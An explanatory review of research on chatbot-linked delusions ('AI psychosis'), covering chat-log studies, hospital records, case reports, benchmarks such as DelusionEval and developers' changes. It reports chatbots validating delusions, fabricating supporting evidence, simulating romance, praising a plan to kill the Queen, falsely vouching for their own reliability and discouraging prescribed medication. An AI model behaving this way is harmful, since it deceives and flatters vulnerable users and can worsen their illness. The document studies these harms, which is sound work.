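The chatbot's influence on itself is only slightly stronger and longer-lasting than the user's influence on themselves, yet its average is nearly three times as large. Much of that gap arises because chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in only 15.3%, so chatbots influenced themselves more often. The model doesn't explain why chatbots endorsed delusions so much more often, though sycophancy might be the reason.

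The self-consistency path could also include validation. Suppose a user has explained a theory of time travel and then writes only "go on". That message endorses nothing, so it counts as non-delusional. If the chatbot keeps praising the theory because the user's earlier messages showed belief in it, the reply is validation, but the model would attribute it mainly to the chatbot's own earlier messages.

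A persistent topic would have a similar effect. If someone discussed telepathy in one conversation and recipes in another, delusional messages would follow one another in the first and be absent from the second, even if no message influenced the next. The model accounts for differences between people, but apparently not between one person's conversations, so what it measures as self-influence may be the effect of a shared topic. That would also help explain why self-influence lasts about equally long in users and chatbots.

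Self-consistency is still a plausible cause, because a language model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one. It is a different kind of cause from hallucination, validation and intimacy because it could prolong any of them, whether the first message was a fabricated test result, an endorsement or a declaration of love. The analysis uses a single label for all delusional content, so it doesn't show which of these the chatbot was repeating.

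### Why prediction is not proof

Mehta and colleagues also tested whether chatbots influenced users at all by fitting a one-way model, in which chatbots echo users' delusions but don't affect what users write. The full model, which includes this effect, fitted significantly better (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). But with about 390,000 messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant, and the full model improved the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by only about 1%.

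The test relies on *Granger causality*, named after the economist Clive Granger. A chatbot's delusional statements Granger-cause a user's if they help predict the user's next delusional statement better than the user's earlier messages do alone.

This is stronger evidence of causation than finding that both parties make delusional statements in the same conversations, because causes come before their effects. But one message can predict another without causing it. The labels record what people write, which can differ from what they believe. For example, a user who already thinks that the neighbours are spying on him might only hint at it. If the chatbot puts the suspicion into words and he then states it openly, the chatbot's message predicts his, although he believed it all along.

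The labelling might create some apparent influence. The program that labelled each message also saw the three messages before it. If a delusional reply from the chatbot made the program more likely to label the user's next, ambiguous message as delusional, the chatbot would seem to influence the user even if it didn't. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as correct, although human raters confirmed only about two-thirds of the "delusional" labels on user messages.

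They write that an experiment would provide better evidence, but that deliberately producing long delusional episodes would be unethical. They modelled only endorsements of delusions, not refusals or corrections. Their results therefore can't show whether a single honest answer would have broken the chatbot's self-consistency, a question raised by Brooks's repeated requests for a reality check.

### Whose conversations these are

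Moore's and Mehta's results come from the same 19 people, so they don't confirm each other independently. Many participants belonged to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and Brooks helped the researchers find participants. The group's founder told Futurism that the findings matched the 350 cases the group had received. But those cases come from the same source as many of the logs, so similar results are unsurprising.

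Even among the 19, a few people supplied most of the data. One log contains 121,415 messages, and the two largest make up almost half of the total. Five people contributed one conversation each. Moore and colleagues partly correct for this by averaging across participants, but averages over 19 people are imprecise. They also had no diagnoses or health outcomes for the participants, which studies of psychiatric records can provide.

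The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. If ChatGPT also affirmed most users who came to no harm, its high rate of affirmation couldn't by itself explain why these 19 users were harmed, though it might still be one of several necessary causes. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same codes to the logs of people who used the same chatbot just as heavily without becoming deluded.

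Of the messages with a known model, 81% came from GPT-4o, which was unusually sycophantic. Another 11.8% came from GPT-5, which still produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but there was too little data to compare the two models. Validation might therefore be more prominent in these logs than in delusional conversations with a less flattering chatbot.

Labeling errors add more uncertainty. Across all 28 codes, the program's labels matched the majority view of human raters on 77.9% of the messages they checked, but the raters rejected 116 of the 299 labels it had assigned. The raters also disagreed with one another fairly often, with an agreement score of 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

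Sharma and colleagues avoided some of these problems by sampling conversations at random instead of from people who had reported harm. But they could see only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow a belief that developed over several weeks. Claude's behavior and users may also differ from ChatGPT's. In both sets of logs, validation is common when chatbots support distorted beliefs, but neither group altered a chatbot's replies to see what difference that would make. Mehta and colleagues suggest testing chatbots by replaying real delusional conversations, which would let researchers compare how different models respond to the same history.

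## The user's part and rival accounts of the cause

Replaying a conversation on several chatbots can show how their answers differ, but not why most people who get flattering or false answers never become deluded. Some researchers therefore doubt that these three chatbot behaviours best explain the cases, and either propose a different list or look for the cause in the exchange between user and chatbot. Sceptics suspect that many of the delusions would have developed without a chatbot.

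### Evidence tailored to one person

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that three characteristics of chatbots combine in an "amplification spiral". The first is *linguistic alignment*, in which the chatbot copies the user's vocabulary and sentence structure. The second is *hyperpersonalized generation*, in which it produces new material from the user's ideas, history and earlier conversations. The third is sycophancy. They do not list factual error separately, and they treat emotional closeness as part of personalization.

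Augustin and colleagues illustrate linguistic alignment with a Gemini user who panicked because he couldn't reach "Xia", his supposed romantic partner. The chatbot dropped its usual long replies and answered in short sentences like his own: "You have reached me. I am right here." The reply also confirmed that Xia existed, so the example doesn't show what the matching style contributed. Augustin and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether closer alignment makes delusions more likely.

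The case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, an American who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, is a stronger example of their second factor. He had asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT praised his "great eye" and agreed "100%" that the receipt needed a full analysis. It then claimed to have found references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and an ancient demonic sigil.

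The chatbot's agreement with him explains why it praised him, but not why it listed new findings about the receipt. A chatbot that only agreed with him could have said the receipt looked suspicious and left him to work out why. This one gave him several new findings that matched his own history and fears. Similarly, when his mother became angry after he switched off a printer they shared, the chatbot reportedly suggested that her reaction was "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset", presenting a household quarrel as evidence of a plot.

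However, personalization may not be a separate cause. The chatbot fabricated findings on the receipt that validated his suspicions, and personalization explains only why it invented those particular findings. Personalization could also weaken a false belief, since a chatbot that remembers a user's history could point out that he has found hidden messages before and that none of them led anywhere. Personalization may therefore make replies more convincing, while validation determines whether they support the user's belief or challenge it.

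An experiment could isolate the effect of personal details by giving people equally false and equally supportive replies, some with details from their own lives and some without. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than half a percentage point. But those chatbots had little information about the people they were persuading, while Soelberg's chatbot had a personal history to draw on.

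Augustin and colleagues call their scheme a hypothesis and emphasise that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. They based it on a selective literature review that included preprints and media reports. They suggest that sycophancy may matter most of the three factors.

### A loop between two sets of biases

Dohnány and colleagues argue that chatbots' flaws explain the harm only in combination with users' biases. People prefer information that supports what they already think (*confirmation bias*), reason their way towards comforting conclusions (*motivated reasoning*) and attribute human qualities to machines (*anthropomorphism*). Chatbots tend to agree, adopt whatever role the conversation suggests and sound human. If a user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot takes it seriously, the user's next message will probably express more suspicion, which shapes the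 chatbot's next reply. The researchers call this *bidirectional belief amplification*.

They illustrated it with conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played an employee whose team hadn't invited them to lunch, and the researchers varied how paranoid the employee was. The other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and a separate copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

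Over 300 conversations, a more paranoid chatbot message predicted a more paranoid user message next (β = 0.374). The user's influence on the chatbot was slightly stronger (β = 0.450). Both estimates control for which personalities were paired, the point in the conversation and each speaker's own earlier paranoia.

Multiplying the two coefficients (0.374 × 0.450) suggests that a rise in the user's paranoia comes back through the chatbot at roughly 17% of its original size, so the exchange alone would soon fade out. In a simple linear model, paranoia keeps growing only if the speakers also retain enough of their own earlier paranoia. If both retain the same share, it has to be more than about 59% from one turn to the next. For paranoia to keep growing, a loop of this strength would therefore need self-consistency or a stubborn user, as well as agreement.

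The main objection is that no human took part. Both speakers were GPT-4o-mini, so the result may show only that the model picks up the tone of earlier messages. The researchers also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users reveal little about human thinking. Mehta and colleagues' chat logs come from real users, so they are better evidence of influence in both directions.

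Even if the loop is real, the three behaviours can still contribute to it separately, and how much each contributes would depend on the user. For example, some people with psychosis form firm beliefs on very little evidence, a tendency known as *jumping to conclusions*. One validating reply might affect them more than ten would affect someone else. The loop also needs both the user's biases and a chatbot that amplifies them. A company can't remove the biases, but it can make its chatbot less likely to amplify them. Three of the paper's nine authors work at Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind, and an account that partly attributes the cause to users is convenient for such companies. However, the paper also calls for stricter safety testing and regulation.

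### Falsehoods that begin with the user

The philosopher Lucy Osler argues that a user and a chatbot can develop a delusion together, and she objects to the idea that the chatbot produces an error which the user then believes. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) starts from *distributed cognition*, the theory that thinking can extend beyond the brain to the tools a person uses. The theory's best-known example is Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as his memory.

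Osler replaces Otto's notebook with a chatbot. When Otto asks it for his favourite places in New York, its list includes the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist. He then searches Manhattan for the museum he "remembers". The chatbot's falsehood becomes part of Otto's own remembering.

In her second example, the falsehood begins with the user. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*, and in the weeks before he had discussed this belief and his plan with "Sarai", his companion on the chatbot app Replika. Sarai said it was "impressed" that he was an assassin, called the plan wise and told him he was well trained. When he asked whether it still loved him, it answered, "Absolutely I do". A psychiatric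 assessment after his arrest concluded that he was psychotic, with delusions and auditory hallucinations.

Osler argues that Sarai was both a tool that helped Chail record and develop his plan and a "quasi-Other", which he experienced as a partner who shared his reality. People constantly rely on others to confirm what is real, as when someone asks whether anybody else can hear a ringing noise. If a chatbot takes on that role, its agreement may seem like a second person's testimony. Intimacy could strengthen validation in this way, although Osler's argument doesn't require the user to believe that the chatbot is a person.

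Her account also explains why more accurate chatbots might not solve the problem. Osler observes that if a user asks how to recover an inheritance that the user's mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, a chatbot will probably suggest lawyers. It cannot check whether the inheritance exists. On questions about a user's life, it often has little to rely on except what the user has told it.

Even when a user and a chatbot produce a belief together, their contributions can be separated. Chail supplied the belief that he was an assassin, but he didn't write the chatbot's reply that he was well trained, and Replika's developer could have built a chatbot that questioned the plan. Osler does add a useful distinction between falsehoods that a fact-checker might catch and those that only people who know the user could recognise.

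She also suggests, more speculatively, that Sarai's support helped Chail to act. Psychiatrists have long noted that many patients never act on their delusions, and a partner who shares the delusion might make it seem more real. But some people acted on delusions before chatbots existed, and nobody can tell whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without Sarai.

### Delusions that might have occurred anyway

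Osler and Dohnány still give the chatbot part of the blame, but on the sceptical account it may contribute only the subject matter of the delusion. People with psychosis have had delusions about radio, television, satellites and the internet as each came into use. In *Machine madness*, a report on a patient whose psychosis involved both drugs and AI, Caldwell and Ho (2025) observe that delusions often reflect themes in the wider society. If so, AI should appear in more delusions as people talk about it more, even if chatbots never make anyone ill.

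Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, include this possibility among four kinds of case that the term "AI psychosis" may cover:

- a psychotic illness for which AI only supplies the theme
- psychosis that AI-related stress sets off in a vulnerable person
- a strongly held idea that a chatbot reinforces but that doesn't amount to psychosis
- mania or depression with psychotic symptoms that involve AI

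They conclude that existing reports can't reliably tell these apart.

The psychiatrist John Torous, who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients with "AI psychosis" after reading about such cases in the news. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he says that it never came. He warns that media reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia, and that people in these cases have often been staying up all night and avoiding others, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT was the cause, because many people in a group that large would be ill whether or not it had any effect on them.

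Torous himself says the comparison with older technology fails in one respect. He can convince a patient that the television isn't talking to him, but a chatbot does reply, and it may endorse the delusion or say it loves him.

The claim that people would have become ill anyway also assumes that vulnerability always leads to illness. In Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, the researcher Kwame McKenzie notes that many people with early signs of psychotic thinking never develop psychosis. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* applies the *stress-vulnerability model*, in which predisposition and stress together cause illness, and treats the chatbot as a new source of stress. On this view, someone close to becoming ill might become ill sooner because of a chatbot, or might otherwise never have become ill, while most users would notice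 no effect.

Even if an illness would have occurred anyway, the content of the delusion can affect what happens next. A delusion about a distant satellite is less dangerous to a patient's mother than a delusion that she is guarding surveillance equipment.

### What hospital records show

Hospital records are a better test of the sceptical account than news reports, because researchers can search those of every patient at an institution. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, knew of only one published analysis of how often such cases occur. In it, Østergaard's group in Aarhus, Denmark, searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients for potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use. A clinical note can record that a patient became worse while using a chatbot, but it can't show whether the chatbot's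 messages were false, validating or affectionate unless it includes them.

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The researchers classified 28 people, about one in 7,700, as having AI psychosis, defined as psychosis linked with chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of AI.

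That second group supports part of the sceptical account. As far as the records show, these patients had delusions about AI but had never conversed with one, so none of the three chatbot behaviours could have caused their delusions.

The two groups also differed. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) describes a third group, whose members had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

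| Group | Patients | In their first episode of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked with chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded use | 28 | 29% |
| Neutral use of AI | 17 | 18% |

If chatbots contributed only subject matter, there would be no obvious reason for the first two groups to differ so much. By a standard test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But first-episode patients may be younger and use chatbots more, or clinicians may ask new patients more about what they have been doing.

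The 61% figure also doesn't mean that chatbots caused new illness in most of these patients. The researchers rated the chatbot's role in each case using categories proposed by Torous and his colleagues. They rated it an *amplifier*, which worsened existing symptoms, in 18 cases, the *object* of the delusion in 6, a *catalyst*, which set off new symptoms, in only 3, and a *co-author* of a harmful story in 1. So for at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients, the chatbot was not rated a catalyst. Symptoms can develop for some time before anyone recognises a first episode. The rating system has not been clinically validated.

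Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what they are experiencing. A chatbot could harm such a person by validating a frightening explanation they already have, or by confidently supplying a false one that frightens them. The records don't distinguish between these two causes.

The 28 cases offer only indirect evidence about validation. Twenty-four occurred after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with the model's sycophancy. That period makes up about 57% of the time they studied, so about 16 cases would have fallen in it if the cases were spread evenly. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had more reason to ask about them. Any of these changes could explain the increase.

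The low overall rate is consistent with Torous's experience, because at one case in 7,700 patients, most clinics would see few or none. But the rate is probably an underestimate, since a search of medical records can find chatbot use only if someone wrote it down.

### Two patients and their chat logs

In two published cases, doctors could read what the chatbot had written. Of the two, *You're Not Crazy*, the report on the woman who thought she was in touch with her dead brother, provides stronger evidence of new illness. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues found no earlier psychosis or mania, though she had a history of depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

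Antena 3's *O tânără, cadru medical, a ajuns la psihiatrie* gives more of the conversation. The woman, who worked in medicine, had been on duty for 36 hours and wondered whether her brother, a software engineer, had left some digital trace of himself. During another sleepless night, she asked GPT-4o to help her talk to him again and to use the energy of magical realism. It first replied that it couldn't replace him, but later offered what seemed to be information about his digital traces and mentioned tools for "digital resurrection". Joseph Pierre, the psychiatrist who led the report, says that before these conversations she didn't believe she could communicate with her brother.

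This order of events suggests a larger role for chatbot error than in most cases. She began with a wish and a question, not a belief for the chatbot to validate. If GPT-4o invented the traces, they may have helped create her belief, which it then validated by assuring her that she wasn't crazy. But she had asked for something magical, so GPT-4o may have been continuing a story at her request. The case is a poor one for judging simulated intimacy because her attachment was to her brother, and the published messages don't present the chatbot as her friend or partner. Sleep loss and stimulant medication are also possible causes.

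Months later, after she had stopped taking antipsychotic medication, she used ChatGPT again and her delusions returned. When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a reaction, they check whether the symptoms disappear when the patient stops the drug and return when the patient takes it again. Her case follows a similar pattern but is hard to interpret, because both her medication and her chatbot use had changed. MedPage Today (2025) reports that she found the newer version of ChatGPT "much harder to manipulate". If it was less agreeable, heavy validation may not have been necessary for the relapse, or the illness may no longer have depended on the chatbot.

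*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, more psilocybin in liquid form, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. The doctors diagnosed a manic episode caused by drugs, which they consider a more likely cause than ChatGPT. Morrin is cautious about blaming the chatbot here even though he is one of the three researchers behind the amplification-spiral hypothesis.

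The man gave his doctors a transcript of a conversation with GPT-4o that contains all three behaviours. GPT-4o often validated his grandiose ideas ("Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed."). When he asked whether its answers were correct, it said they were, and that everything it had written came from psychological science and "a deep care for you". This reply combined a false claim about its reliability with simulated intimacy. But GPT-4o also advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to publish a two-hour recording of his thoughts.

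A mostly true reply can still mislead. When he asked what mania was, GPT-4o explained that it usually involves a loss of insight, then praised him for checking in and wanting care. The description of mania is roughly right, but the reply implies that someone who asks about mania probably doesn't have it, which a fact-check of the definition alone would miss.

The transcript can't show that GPT-4o caused the delusions, because the drugs and lack of sleep could have done so without it. The evidence that the chatbot affected his treatment is stronger. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed in the emergency department, and he gave its advice as a reason for refusing the drug. A chatbot can therefore prolong or worsen an illness even if the illness would have occurred without it.

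Looking back, the man said he had become attached to the chatbot and dependent on its feedback, and had ignored his family, friends and doctors. He also said that another language model, given the same prompt, had suggested seeing a doctor. That comparison is informal because he used a single prompt outside the long conversation.

Hospital staff restricted his devices under a care plan that included the words "no ChatGPT". His grandiose ideas faded over the next two weeks, but he was also taking olanzapine, sleeping properly and no longer using drugs. The ban ended any errors, validation and intimacy at once, so we can't tell from his recovery which of them mattered.

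## What happens when one behaviour is reduced

Developers and lawmakers have tried narrower remedies than a hospital ban on ChatGPT, such as training a chatbot not to endorse false beliefs or requiring a notice that it isn't human. Each remedy is also a rough test of whether the behaviour it targets causes harmful beliefs. If a company halved validation and just as many users became deluded, validation would look less important than the chat logs suggest. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, making the chatbot truthful and warning users each reduced delusional spirals but didn't eliminate them. For real products, there is good evidence about how the chatbots' replies changed but very little about what happened to users.

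### Replaying harmful conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how newer models would have answered people who came to harm. They took 589 excerpts, most close to 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 users in the group Moore had studied earlier. For each user message, the tested model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. GPT-5.1 judged the reply, and the test then moved on to the next message in the original log, so the tested model's replies never changed the course of the conversation.

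The judge looked for 16 behaviours in five groups. The sycophantic group includes praise and claims that the user's ideas have grand significance. The delusional group covers endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, misrepresenting the chatbot's abilities and using metaphysical themes. The relational group covers romance, friendship and claims of a unique bond. The other two groups cover encouraging or discouraging violence and self-harm.

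The table shows how often replies contained the behaviour for which the researchers had chosen the excerpt.

| Source of the replies | Sycophantic | Delusional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 62.2% | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 35.5% | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, an older model | about 21% | 32.3% | about 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 15.6% | 11.1% |

GPT-5.4 was about as sycophantic as GPT-4 Turbo but scored half as high on the other two measures. Part of the reason is that the sycophancy score counts both harmless and dangerous replies. Both models praised or encouraged users in more than 60% of replies, but GPT-5.4 attributed grand significance to users in 6.7%, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4 Turbo. A smaller version of GPT-5.4, for example, received the highest possible affirmation score for a reply that congratulated a user on 30 days of sobriety.

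The delusional score also combines behaviours that occur at different rates. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of replies but used metaphysical themes in 41.1%. The separation is therefore clearer between individual behaviours than between groups of them.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Misrepresents its abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 58.2% | 53.1% |
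| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 36.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 5.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but was just as romantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was nearly three times as romantic as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and scored 27.0% on the whole relational group, against Haiku's 13.6%. Yet the two endorsed delusions equally often. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector raised intimacy and sycophancy together, but these comparisons show that one can change a lot while the other hardly changes. But the romantic excerpts came from only six people, so a few unusual relationships could have influenced those figures.

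Less sycophantic models did not always protect users better. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had the lowest sycophancy score (9.9%), but it discouraged violence or self-harm in only 5.0% of the replies assessed for this, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

Extra reasoning before each reply made little difference either. When one user wanted to travel the world telling people about a chatbot's birth, a larger Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim sentience "in a scientific sense" and treated the exchange as fiction. It then told the user that this was "the mission I was born for", without saying that the exchange was fiction.

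### How much of the improvement is real

Every model scored lower than the original chatbots on sycophantic, delusional and relational behaviour. Much of this drop comes from how the researchers chose the conversations. They looked for excerpts in which a behaviour was frequent and checked by hand that it had occurred, so even the original chatbots would probably score lower if they responded to the same conversations again.

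GPT-4o wrote about 64% of the original replies. When the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts, its score for delusional behaviour was 36 points below the original chatbots' score. GPT-5.4's was 71 points below, so about half of the apparent improvement occurred without a newer model. For sycophancy, nearly two-thirds of it did. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the repeated GPT-4o is fairer, and GPT-5.4 still scores 34.7 points lower on delusional behaviour and 24.8 points lower on relational behaviour.

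Selection may not explain all of GPT-4o's change. The repeated test lacked ChatGPT's memory of other conversations and its hidden instructions, and may have used a different version of the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's ordinary interface with the programming interface that researchers use for automated tests, and found large differences across 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the ordinary interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, escalated less and reinforced delusions less. Because all three were lower, the comparison does not show which one matters most to users.

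DelusionEval measures chatbots' replies, not their effect on users' beliefs. The 18 users never read GPT-5.4's answers. They might have found them convincing, argued with them or moved to a more agreeable chatbot. The test also puts a model in the middle of a conversation that another chatbot helped to create, and a newer model might never have reached that point by itself. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't show that a model is clinically safe. They published the benchmark in August 2026 and appear to have released no scores for later models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

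### The effect of longer histories

In a further experiment, Moore and colleagues placed up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before the excerpt. They then estimated the effect of length on GPT-5.4's replies with an equation of the form

chance of the behaviour = α + β₁ × (additional messages / 100) + β₂ × (share of earlier replies with the behaviour / 0.1).

The second term accounts for the possibility that a long history affects the model only because it contains more bad examples. With that share held fixed, each additional 100 messages raised relational behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. The effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero. In a simpler comparison, 350 additional messages raised the rate at which replies failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

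If general agreeableness were causing the delusional replies, sycophancy should have risen too. It did not, but this may be because the sycophancy score includes ordinary praise, which was already common in short conversations. The equation also controls for the share of earlier replies that showed a behaviour, not the number, so 10 romantic replies out of 20 count the same as 200 out of 400. But 200 might make the model more likely to give another romantic reply. Some of the effect of length could therefore still be self-consistency.

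Longer histories don't make every model worse. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models one simulated delusional conversation at three lengths, and human raters coded the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies and tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer replies and intervened more strongly as the history grew. The simulated conversation escalated steadily, which may have made the danger easier to recognise than in the real logs where GPT-5.4 deteriorated.

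### What OpenAI changed and measured

OpenAI has published some of the most useful evidence that the behaviours can change separately. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version.

| Test | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies to users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
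| Acceptable replies on emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Hallucination rate on factual questions | 49% | 52% |

The factual questions come from SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short questions. After the update, the model handled delusions and attachment much better, but its ordinary factual errors stayed the same or rose slightly. This shows that a developer can reduce validation of delusions without reducing factual errors. In October, the model's correct answers and hallucinations added up to 96%, so it apparently declined very few questions and was still guessing, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. However, SimpleQA doesn't test the kind of fabrication Brooks received.

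The model's scores for handling delusion and reliance rose together because OpenAI had trained it on both. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in live use, undesirable replies fell by an estimated 65% in conversations about mental health and about 80% in those about emotional reliance. Clinicians found smaller improvements over GPT-4o, of 39% for mental health and 42% for emotional reliance. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable in 71–77% of cases.

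The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement for the same reason that DelusionEval does. OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models gave poor replies, so the August version started from an unusually low score. The live figures don't have this problem, but they depend on OpenAI's own definitions and on detecting conversations that are very rare.

An example published by OpenAI shows how a reply can correct a belief without being cold. A user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model answers, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts," but it also acknowledges the user's fear, suggests ways to calm down and recommends talking to someone. In another example, a user prefers chatbots to people. The model encourages human contact, but first it says, "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me," which is a small claim to have feelings.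 OpenAI's measure of emotional reliance thus mainly tests whether a model discourages dependence, and a model can do well on it while simulating some intimacy.

A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and described it as warmer and more conversational, according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the percentage of acceptable replies.

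| Model | Delusions, psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 68.4% | 78.5% |

The Instant model became more conversational and scored lower on both tests, which fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warmth training makes models more agreeable. But OpenAI had also changed how the model followed instructions and when it reasoned, so warmth may not be the cause. The Thinking model improved by 22 points on delusions and fell by 3 on reliance, which looks like another case of one behaviour improving while the other got worse. However, its replies on emotional reliance improved in early live tests, a result in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence.

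Revising the tests can also change the scores. OpenAI's October document gives the August version of GPT-5 Instant a score of 50.7% on emotional reliance, and the November document gives the same version 68.8%. A 3-point difference between models therefore means little, since a new edition of the test can change one model's score by 18 points.

OpenAI has since changed its methods. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a mental health test with simulated users, so the chatbot's replies can affect what the user writes next. OpenAI's newest rules also address intimacy more directly. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, and OpenAI trained it not to engage in romantic role-play with anyone under 18. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance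 among under-18s, again based on judgements of its replies to difficult test cases.

### Less sycophancy and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI also measured sycophancy separately and found that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5, according to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*. If every sycophantic reply were equally harmful and nothing else affected the harm, harm from these replies should have fallen by more than half. OpenAI has published no figures on users' beliefs that would test this.

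Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude in March and April 2026 and found sycophancy most often when people wanted relationship advice. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Anthropic used the findings in training and said that Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. But Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest in 31.1% of its replies to DelusionEval's romantic excerpts. A developer may therefore improve how a model advises people about their partners without changing how it acts as a partner itself.

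Cheng told the newspaper that a model "has no idea which parts of a prompt are wrong" and has to accept the user's framing. Osler similarly pointed out that some falsehoods are recognisable only to people who know the user. Both problems limit any remedy that relies on the chatbot noticing a delusion.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but soon restored it for paying customers after many users objected. It later discontinued the model, according to Hindustan Times. The protests suggest that users had become attached to GPT-4o or preferred its style. Its removal would be a weak test of how validation affects beliefs, because users lost a familiar companion, its praise and its particular errors all at once, and some could move to other chatbots.

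Google took a more selective approach with Gemini. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) says that Google trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". For minors, Google also has protections meant to stop Gemini from using language that simulates intimacy, claiming to be human or encouraging emotional dependence. The announcement doesn't list these limits for adults.

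That difference could in principle help separate the causes, since adults and minors both get a chatbot with less validation, but only minors get one that also has less intimacy. But minors and adults differ in many other ways, and Google published no measurements with its announcement. A better test would randomly assign adults of the same age to one of the two versions.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

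Some laws target the belief that the user is talking to a person. New York requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. California also requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors.

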